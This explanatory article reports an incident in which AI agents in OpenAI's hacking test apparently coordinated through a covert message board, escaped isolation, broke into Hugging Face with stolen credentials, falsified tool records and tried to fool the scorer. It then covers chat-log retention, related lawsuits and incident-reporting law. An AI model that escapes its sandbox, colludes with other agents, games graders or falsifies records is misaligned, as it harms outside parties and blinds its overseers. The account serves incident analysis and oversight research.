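OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. But the agents all downloaded software packages through the same internal service, Artifactory.

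Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, they began to leave each other messages in Artifactory and also found a way through it to the internet. There they came across login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

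Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and the company connected that activity to the intrusion a day later.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

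OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A check during the second visit suggested that these transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and when OpenAI repeated the check, it found a share of roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. All of them included the chain of thought, and many were millions of tokens long.

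The simpler rule was better because it didn't depend on what OpenAI already knew about the attack, whereas a search for known steps mostly finds more of the same steps.

The investigators also had OpenAI's 20 July copy of the message board. The agents had used a part of Artifactory's storage that held about 20 million files and folders. They wrote their messages as folder names that all began with the same two letters. About 1.2 million entries began with those letters. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication.

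Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files, which agents shared by cutting them up to fit in folder names. The 5,855 identified files accounted for 1,048,169 entries, about 179 each. The investigators decoded 4,489 of these files but ran or inspected far fewer. There were also about 63,000 ordinary messages.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The board was hard to understand on its own. Messages were short, full of abbreviations and signed with names the agents had chosen themselves. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one apologised for accidentally impersonating another. "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, but Wijk and colleagues took it for a stage in a joint project during their first two visits. A successor later took over the name and assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

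They solved this by finding the step in a transcript where an agent wrote a given message. The surrounding steps show what the agent was trying to do, and its chain of thought often gives the reason. Other transcripts show which agents read the message and what they did next.

To do this on a large scale, they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each context window in the transcripts and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, with a short explanation of each. They then matched messages some agents had written with those others had read. The resulting database has about 110,000 entries, more than the board held, partly because it seems to include duplicates and messages that agents tried and failed to post.

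On 9 July, the agent that had started the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, another agent found some and posted them. The board records only this exchange. Tracing it through the second agent's chain of thought revealed that this agent needed to report to a third, which had probably passed the request on. The investigators say "probably" because they noticed this link only after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check it.

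Tracing shows that an agent read a message before it acted, but not that it would have done otherwise without the message.

### How much of the activity the transcripts cover

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files. An AI analyst then searched all the transcripts for the step at which an agent had written each one. It found the exact step for 93 messages. For six more it found the likely agent but not the step, and for one it found neither. (The published breakdown of these cases adds up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

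The analyst found an agent for 99 of the 100 messages, so Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. Because some steps are missing, they estimate that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of board activity. The margin of error is fairly wide with a sample of this size. If 93 out of 100 are present, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

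The estimate also applies only to the message board. The sample couldn't include agents that read messages but never wrote any, or agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The search that selected the transcripts would have missed the second group too. "A bit over 90%" is therefore a good estimate of how much of the agents' conversation the investigators had, but a less certain estimate of how much of the attack they had.

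### Estimating when each action took place

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the steps in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. This was a serious gap, because it's hard to tell which agent influenced another without knowing which acted first.

The investigators looked for steps at which an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a web response with a fresh timestamp. They then assumed that the steps between two such points were evenly spaced. If an agent learned the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and the time $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

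$$\hat t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, the estimate for step 45 is 10:02:30. But if step 41 was a download that took eight minutes, step 45 actually happened after 10:08.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid one known time at a time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur in clusters, so a hidden time usually has others close to it. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 steps. The known times were right to within seconds, and the estimates between them were right to within a few minutes. Estimates may be off by hours near the start or end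 of a run, or where an agent rarely saw a clock.

The results fit OpenAI's table of key events quite well. Wijk and colleagues date the first commands an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers to around 16:00 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI dates them to 16:07. This confirmation is only partly independent, since the investigators took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines.

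The start of the message board is harder to match. In OpenAI's table, the first message on the rebuilt Artifactory appears at 16:01 on 8 July, but the investigators date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. OpenAI may have counted a test folder as the first message. In the transcripts, the agent that started the board discovered that it could create folders, made several as a test, and first used one to ask for help seven hours later. A storage log would record a test folder and a message in the same way, and only the chain of thought shows when the agent began to address other agents.

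### Records that the agents falsified

Some agents tampered with the records of their own tool calls. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These records show a command that didn't run as written, or a result that the command didn't produce. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests of the method. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they already knew about. They can't rule out a more ambitious falsification, which might leave no visible trace, but they would have expected to see intermediate attempts first.

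A transcript with a false observation $o_k$ can still accurately record what the model received, because the agent got the false result too, but it's wrong about what happened on the machine. To find out what happened there, an investigator needs a log from a place the agent can't reach, such as the service at the other end of the connection.

The chain of thought was more reliable in this respect. Agents wrote openly about their attempts to falsify records, and a search of all the transcripts found no agent that planned to disguise its reasoning as well. Many agents also wanted to delete earlier transcript entries, but the investigators found no case where one had succeeded by 13 July.

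OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. But the investigators found altered tool results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use other logs. OpenAI's report doesn't specify which logs it means.

### Other gaps in the record

Most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers sometimes reset. A reset wiped the latest part of the record and returned the agent to an earlier point in its history, but its messages on the board survived. The investigators estimate that resets alone erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the sample of 100 messages.

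Other transcripts end abruptly. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. Nobody can say what answers these agents would have submitted, or how much further the attack would have gone.

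Agents also communicated outside the main board, including in other parts of Artifactory, an external file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that went through Artifactory. The investigators didn't check this estimate carefully, but their evidence is consistent with it.

The copy of the board may not be entirely intact either. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, apparently without success. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran Artifactory. They could have changed the board then, although they had little reason to. The investigators had no transcripts from that day.

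The most serious gap for establishing cause is that nobody could run the main model again. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access to it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out reruns, which can separate causes from mere correlates. For example, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model has solved, which strongly suggests that impossible tasks contributed. But agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join the board, and an agent that cannot solve its task presumably works for longer. To separate the two effects, an investigator would give some agents an impossible task and others a solvable one, with the same budget and board.

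In a related experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model breaks into other systems during ExploitGym. It found that break-ins could become over 100 times rarer with the software and system prompt from its public products. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say which model it used. It had stopped all use of the internal research model by 25 July. OpenAI also changed the software and the prompt together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

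### AI analysts that made mistakes

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. For each of twelve questions, such as whether any agent had tried to warn a human, the model went through all the transcripts, listed relevant steps and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated steps and a random selection of others and wrote a report.

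The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a misleading description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

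GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

These problems matter most when a search finds nothing. A search for deception missed the falsified tool records. The investigators found examples only in a follow-up analysis, and then added a separate search for tampering. Anyone with the transcripts can look at an example and confirm that agents tampered with records. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, because it depends on the kind of search that missed the falsified records.

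### What Hugging Face could see and what OpenAI could see

Hugging Face began its investigation without any of the transcripts. On 27 July it published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. According to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog entry that quotes the timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. This was presumably the rented sandbox that OpenAI says agents had taken over and used as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

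| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach inside Hugging Face? | Could examine its own systems and the sandbox logs | Could see only what the agents did from its side and what came back |
| Had they altered public models or datasets? | Could check, and had found no sign of it by 16 July | Could not check Hugging Face's copies |
| How many agents were there? | Described a single "autonomous AI agent" | Had a separate transcript for each run |
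| What were their instructions and reasons? | Had to infer them from the actions | Had the prompts and the chains of thought |
| How did they get out of the test environment? | Could see only what arrived from outside | Had the Artifactory logs and transcripts |

The last question went unanswered for a month after the first disclosure. On 28 July, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) praised the detail of Hugging Face's timeline but was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had escaped.

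Neither company could have identified the attacker with certainty from its own logs. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same storage account in its own investigation. These matches linked the two incidents.

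According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also relied largely on its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. The security company Elastic adds that Hugging Face had to use its own analysis agents because commercial models' safeguards blocked the material. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI until the company gave them access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. An investigator who plans to analyse an attack with a commercial model should probably arrange such access in advance.

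The published accounts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI's report drew on work by METR and Redwood, which had relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details.

### The storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July

The agents had used another message board before the July one. According to OpenAI, agents had left each other notes in Artifactory since May, and on 26 June some of them gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity the next day. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down.

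On 5 July, responders found signs of the break-in, took the system offline and preserved its storage. They then set up a new Artifactory with an empty cache, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the messages between agents were.

The preserved storage may be the best record of the older messages, since the switch removed them from the live system. OpenAI's table of events includes agents' activity in Artifactory as early as 20 April and a first message on 12 May. The report doesn't give a source for these entries, but they could well have come from the preserved storage. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript and no board messages from before 6 July. For the rest, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

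The earlier period matters because the internal research model was in training while the old board existed. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of its training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common as training progressed. The model may therefore have learned to look for message boards before the July test began. METR and Redwood couldn't examine this because the training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

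The response in late July protected evidence less, at least as far as the report shows. OpenAI saved the files from the outside storage account and copied the message board, but it also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, the database and the storage. The report doesn't mention whether anyone took snapshots first.

### Motive and other open questions

The evidence is strong that agents communicated without permission, that hundreds of them joined the attack, and that many knew it was outside their task. Several said so in their chains of thought, and one declined to take part for that reason. The exact number of attackers is less certain, because the figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier.

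The main disagreement is about the agents' goal. In a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

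The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An AI analyst found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they point out that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution or for what it revealed about the scoring.

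Still, their reading fits better with what the agents already had. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as answers. They did not submit these strings because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Stolen answers alone would not have solved that problem. Hugging Face could tell from its logs that agents had downloaded private test data, but not that many of the agents no longer needed the answers.

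## Which records are kept, deleted or withheld

The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts because the company had kept them and agreed to share them. Most people who want to know why an AI system failed have less access to the records. A bereaved family, for example, may have only a few screenshots, and the provider may refuse to hand over the rest.

### Four kinds of loss

An investigator may lack a record because it was never created, someone deleted it, its holder refuses to share it, or the law forbids sharing it. The records an investigator does obtain can be wrong.

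| Loss | Examples | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Network calls that an early version of NovaFabric failed to save; requests from customers with a zero-retention contract | Someone else's record of the same event |
| Recorded, then deleted | The March note in the medicine case; old API logs | Backups, and a quick request to stop further deletion |
| Withheld | Chats in another person's account; encrypted reasoning | Consent or a court order |
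| Present but unreliable | Tool results that agents falsified; a logged temperature that the software never sent | A second record, from a place that the agent or the faulty software couldn't write to |

A company that says it can't provide a log may mean that the log never existed, that it no longer exists, or that the company doesn't want to share it. Asking which is useful because a court can force the company to share a log only if the log exists.

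### How long a provider keeps a conversation

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, by OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025), gives the company's retention periods as of October 2025.

| Type of data | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved chats in ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat or the account |
| Deleted chats in ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Up to 30 days after deletion |
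| Deleted or unsaved chats in ChatGPT Team | Up to 30 days |
| Chats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days after deletion |
| API inputs and outputs in OpenAI's logs | 30 days |
| API data that OpenAI stores to continue a conversation | Depends on the customer's settings |
| Zero-retention API | Never logged |
| Data that OpenAI needs for legal or security reasons | Longer, with no stated limit |

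The last row can include chats that a safety system has flagged. Anthropic stated on its privacy pages in 2025 that it kept the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its classifiers for up to seven. Flagging mostly helps preserve records of failures that look dangerous at the time. In the medicine case, a calm answer about a common dose would probably not have been flagged.

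Suppose the company behind the medicine assistant uses OpenAI's API and keeps no logs of its own. The assistant gave the harmful answer on 9 June, so OpenAI would have deleted its logs of it by about 9 July. The investigator opens the account on 15 September, 98 days after the answer. If the company had a zero-retention contract, OpenAI would have had no logs of the answer even on 10 June.

Whether a log survives depends on how long people take to complain. Assume, for illustration, that half of all complaints arrive within $m$ days of the harmful answer, half of the rest within the next $m$ days, and so on. If the provider deletes its logs after $R$ days, the share of complaints that arrive in time is

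$$1 - 2^{-R/m}$$

With $m = 60$, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days would still have them in 29% of cases. Keeping them for 180 days would raise that share to 88%, but the provider would then hold six times as many conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

### The newspapers' lawsuit

A copyright case has tested these retention rules more than any accident has. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and want ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it uses their articles.

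In January 2025, the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to make it preserve all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't said whether it would preserve these chats without a court order, and the newspapers had suggested in a letter that there were many of them. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

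The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, quotes a report that the saved logs remain accessible and that OpenAI must keep data from accounts The New York Times has flagged. According to Lightcap, OpenAI stores "limited historical" data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open. OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

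A chat that an American user deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist, although the user can't see it. This could matter for incidents from that summer that are unrelated to copyright, if a court is willing to order a search.

The newspapers also asked to read 120 million of the logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal information removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

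One reason was that conversations without newspaper text could also be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. There is also a practical reason, as Data Privacy and Security Insider notes, because when one side controls the search tools and matching rules, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem with their first transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for known steps in the attack.

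For a single incident, a sample like this is nearly useless. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so even on a low count of 10 billion, the chance that a given conversation is in the sample is only

$$\frac{20\text{ million}}{10\text{ billion}} = 0.2\%$$

The law firm Anderson Kill calls the chats a one-percent sample, a figure that seems too high. The firm also notes that the sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats. The sample therefore can't show how ChatGPT answers people who would rather leave no record.

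In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Once a company has fixed its system, old logs may be the only evidence of how the system used to behave.

The newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026. Crane-Newman (2026) reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that they accuse it of destroying millions of chat histories and falsely claiming that it couldn't search its data for their articles. Crane-Newman works for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, and the public version of the motion blacks out the testimony behind the accusation. iXBT, a Russian technology site, also reports an allegation, which OpenAI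 denies, that about 19 billion redactions made the 20 million logs almost unusable. That would average 950 redactions per log, which seems unlikely unless the software removed many ordinary words.

On 14 August, OpenAI asked the court to reject the sanctions, which could stop it from relying on the 20 million logs in its own defence. It denies violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). If the newspapers are right, OpenAI deleted some evidence, withheld some by claiming that a search was impossible, and damaged much of the rest through redaction.

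### The Soelberg chats

On 3 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate says in the lawsuit that OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

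The estate had other evidence because Soelberg had posted several hours of videos in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot tells him he isn't mentally ill and supports his suspicion that people are conspiring against him. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* quotes a complaint that draws on the conversations he posted.

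The videos can show what ChatGPT wrote in some conversations, but they are a poor sample of the rest because Soelberg chose what to film and may have left out answers that contradicted him. The lawsuit also claims that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. Only the full history could confirm this, since a single such suggestion would disprove it. The public chats also contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, but he may have discussed either with ChatGPT in chats that aren't public.

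OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. It did not address the merits of the allegations, and the statement that Collins and colleagues quote doesn't mention the missing chats.

Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss it in favour of the state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others and so caused Adams's death is not quite the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm and so caused her son's. The state case has joined about a dozen others against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In August 2026, the judge in charge of those cases approved a team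 of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these decisions settled whether OpenAI has to hand over the chats.

Adams never used ChatGPT, so she had no account for her estate to export. The medicine user can at least open her own chat. When a conversation leads one person to harm another, the victim's family depends on the provider, the account holder's family or a court for the records.

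Courts can quickly order a company to hand over chat logs when the danger is current. On 9 April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. Courts can also block access to records. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York judge who quashed a subpoena for a user's chats because they were legal research for a lawsuit, which the law protects.

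### Two readings of the Raine chats

Disputes can continue after the chats have been obtained. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it in the same coordinated group as the Adams case.

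According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family argues that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist". They say OpenAI had documented the themes of the conversations and could stop dangerous ones, but never did.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company argues that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also says he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts he had several years before he first used it.

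Both sides could be describing the text accurately, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and give harmful answers in between. To judge the figure, a reader would need to know how many messages there were, when the recommendations came and what ChatGPT wrote next. For example, if a single message recommended help and then continued with the dangerous subject, OpenAI could count it as a recommendation while the family would consider it a failure.

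The logs also can't establish what caused Adam's death. Reruns with the original model could estimate how often it would have refused or ended a conversation if OpenAI had designed it differently, but not what he would have done then. Lawyers will probably rely on other evidence for that, such as medical records and testimony from people who knew him.

### The case for keeping less

Privacy is a good reason to delete conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, often without thinking that they are creating a record. OpenAI argued in court that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that chats deserve the same protection (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes its letter).

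Stored conversations can also be used in ways nobody planned. OpenAI kept tens of billions of them in the ordinary course of business, and they became a target in a dispute that didn't involve most of its users. Deleting a conversation prevents anyone from stealing it later. Removing names protects users only partially. Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers may be able to identify individuals even when companies use pseudonyms or combine data from many people.

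Similar concerns apply to the provider's staff and contractors. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Strict access limits would prevent this.

Such limits can make failures harder to diagnose. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, Anthropic describes three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for some users since August. Its privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. Anthropic says this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The bugs were also hard to find because the company's tests had missed them and the symptoms varied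 between types of hardware.

Supporters of longer retention have three main replies. One is redaction, which Wang accepted as part of the solution for the 20 million logs. Redaction suits questions about how often something happens, but it is much less suitable for investigating a single failure, because the sensitive part is often the cause. In the medicine case, software that removed health information would delete the name of the medicine, the dose and the words "once a week". The investigator also couldn't rerun the redacted context faithfully, since the model would receive different text.

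Another reply is to keep the records in sealed storage. OpenAI's separate store for the data from April to September 2025 shows that a large provider can do this, though OpenAI fought the order that made it create the store. The protection depends on the rules about who may open the store, and a later court can change those rules.

The remaining proposal is to give access only to people with a duty of confidentiality. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain detailed records and make them available to investigators on request, with less detail in public reports. The copyright case is a partial test, because a protective order forbids the newspapers' lawyers and experts to disclose the logs or use them commercially. By the newspapers' own account, these people have given OpenAI no cause for concern in two years. OpenAI objected that the order still didn't justify handing over so many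 irrelevant chats.

Stein gave privacy less weight partly because users had voluntarily provided their data to OpenAI. He distinguished this from an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. The distinction is reasonable, but users gave their words to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers, and the friends and relatives they wrote about had not volunteered any data.

A better compromise for accidents might be to delete most conversations early but save a complete copy whenever someone reports harm. The copy would contain the exact request, including the memory notes, the retrieved pages and the system prompt. This would require little extra data, usually kept with the user's consent. It would not have helped Adams, who never saw the chats, and it would not help anyone who connects an illness with a chatbot's answer only after the log is gone. For those cases, somebody has to keep records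 for longer, at least in uses where mistakes can do serious harm.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

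| Rule | Main duty on records or reports | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Not yet binding: December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, and don't spoil the evidence | Depends on the same classification as high-risk, so probably of little effect before those dates |
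| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Document and report serious incidents, and keep the records for at least five years | Voluntary, for developers of the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

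The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Until the rules apply, a company that deploys a high-risk system in Europe can delete its logs after a week without breaking Articles 19 or 26(6), although other laws may require it to keep them longer.

Six months would have been enough in the medicine case, where a log from 9 June would have lasted until 9 December. But a general chat assistant may not count as high-risk. The Act also sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs for other systems must help with finding risks and monitoring the system, and a company could argue that times, user numbers and error codes are enough. Such a log could be kept for six months without containing the March note or the June page.

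Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate a serious incident. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be valuable because a company under pressure tends to edit the system prompt before looking for the cause. It doesn't clearly cover emergency repairs outside an investigation or scheduled deletion jobs. Wiping the compromised machines, as OpenAI did in July 2026, might also count as containment rather than investigation.

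Sidhu and colleagues list reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, but the deadlines still mean that someone has to start collecting evidence at once.

The third draft of the Code of Practice also required developers to report the "chain of events" and carry out a "root cause analysis", but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU hadn't described how to do such an analysis or which information it should use. A developer could comply by having someone read the transcript and offer an opinion, without rerunning anything.

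The California and New York laws apply to developers of the largest models and mainly concern catastrophic harm. Neither sets a retention period for ordinary chats. California lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. Its definition of a critical safety incident, which New York has adopted, includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. This counts even if nobody is harmed, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer that doesn't keep chains of thought would find it hard to tell deception from an ordinary mistake, and so might not know whether it had an incident to report.

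### What to save first

RFC 3227, a 2002 guide by Brezinski and Killalea, advises people who investigate computer break-ins to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. It lists the evidence in this order: the contents of the processor, memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the physical layout of the equipment, and backup media.

Suppose one person has to save several items, each of which takes a known time to save and disappears at a known time. If any order saves everything, then following the rule and saving them in order of disappearance does too. Take a plan that works but saves item A just before item B, although B disappears sooner. Swapping them lets B finish earlier, and A then finishes when B used to. That was before B disappeared, so it is also before A disappears. Repeating such swaps turns any successful plan into one that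 saves the items in order of disappearance.

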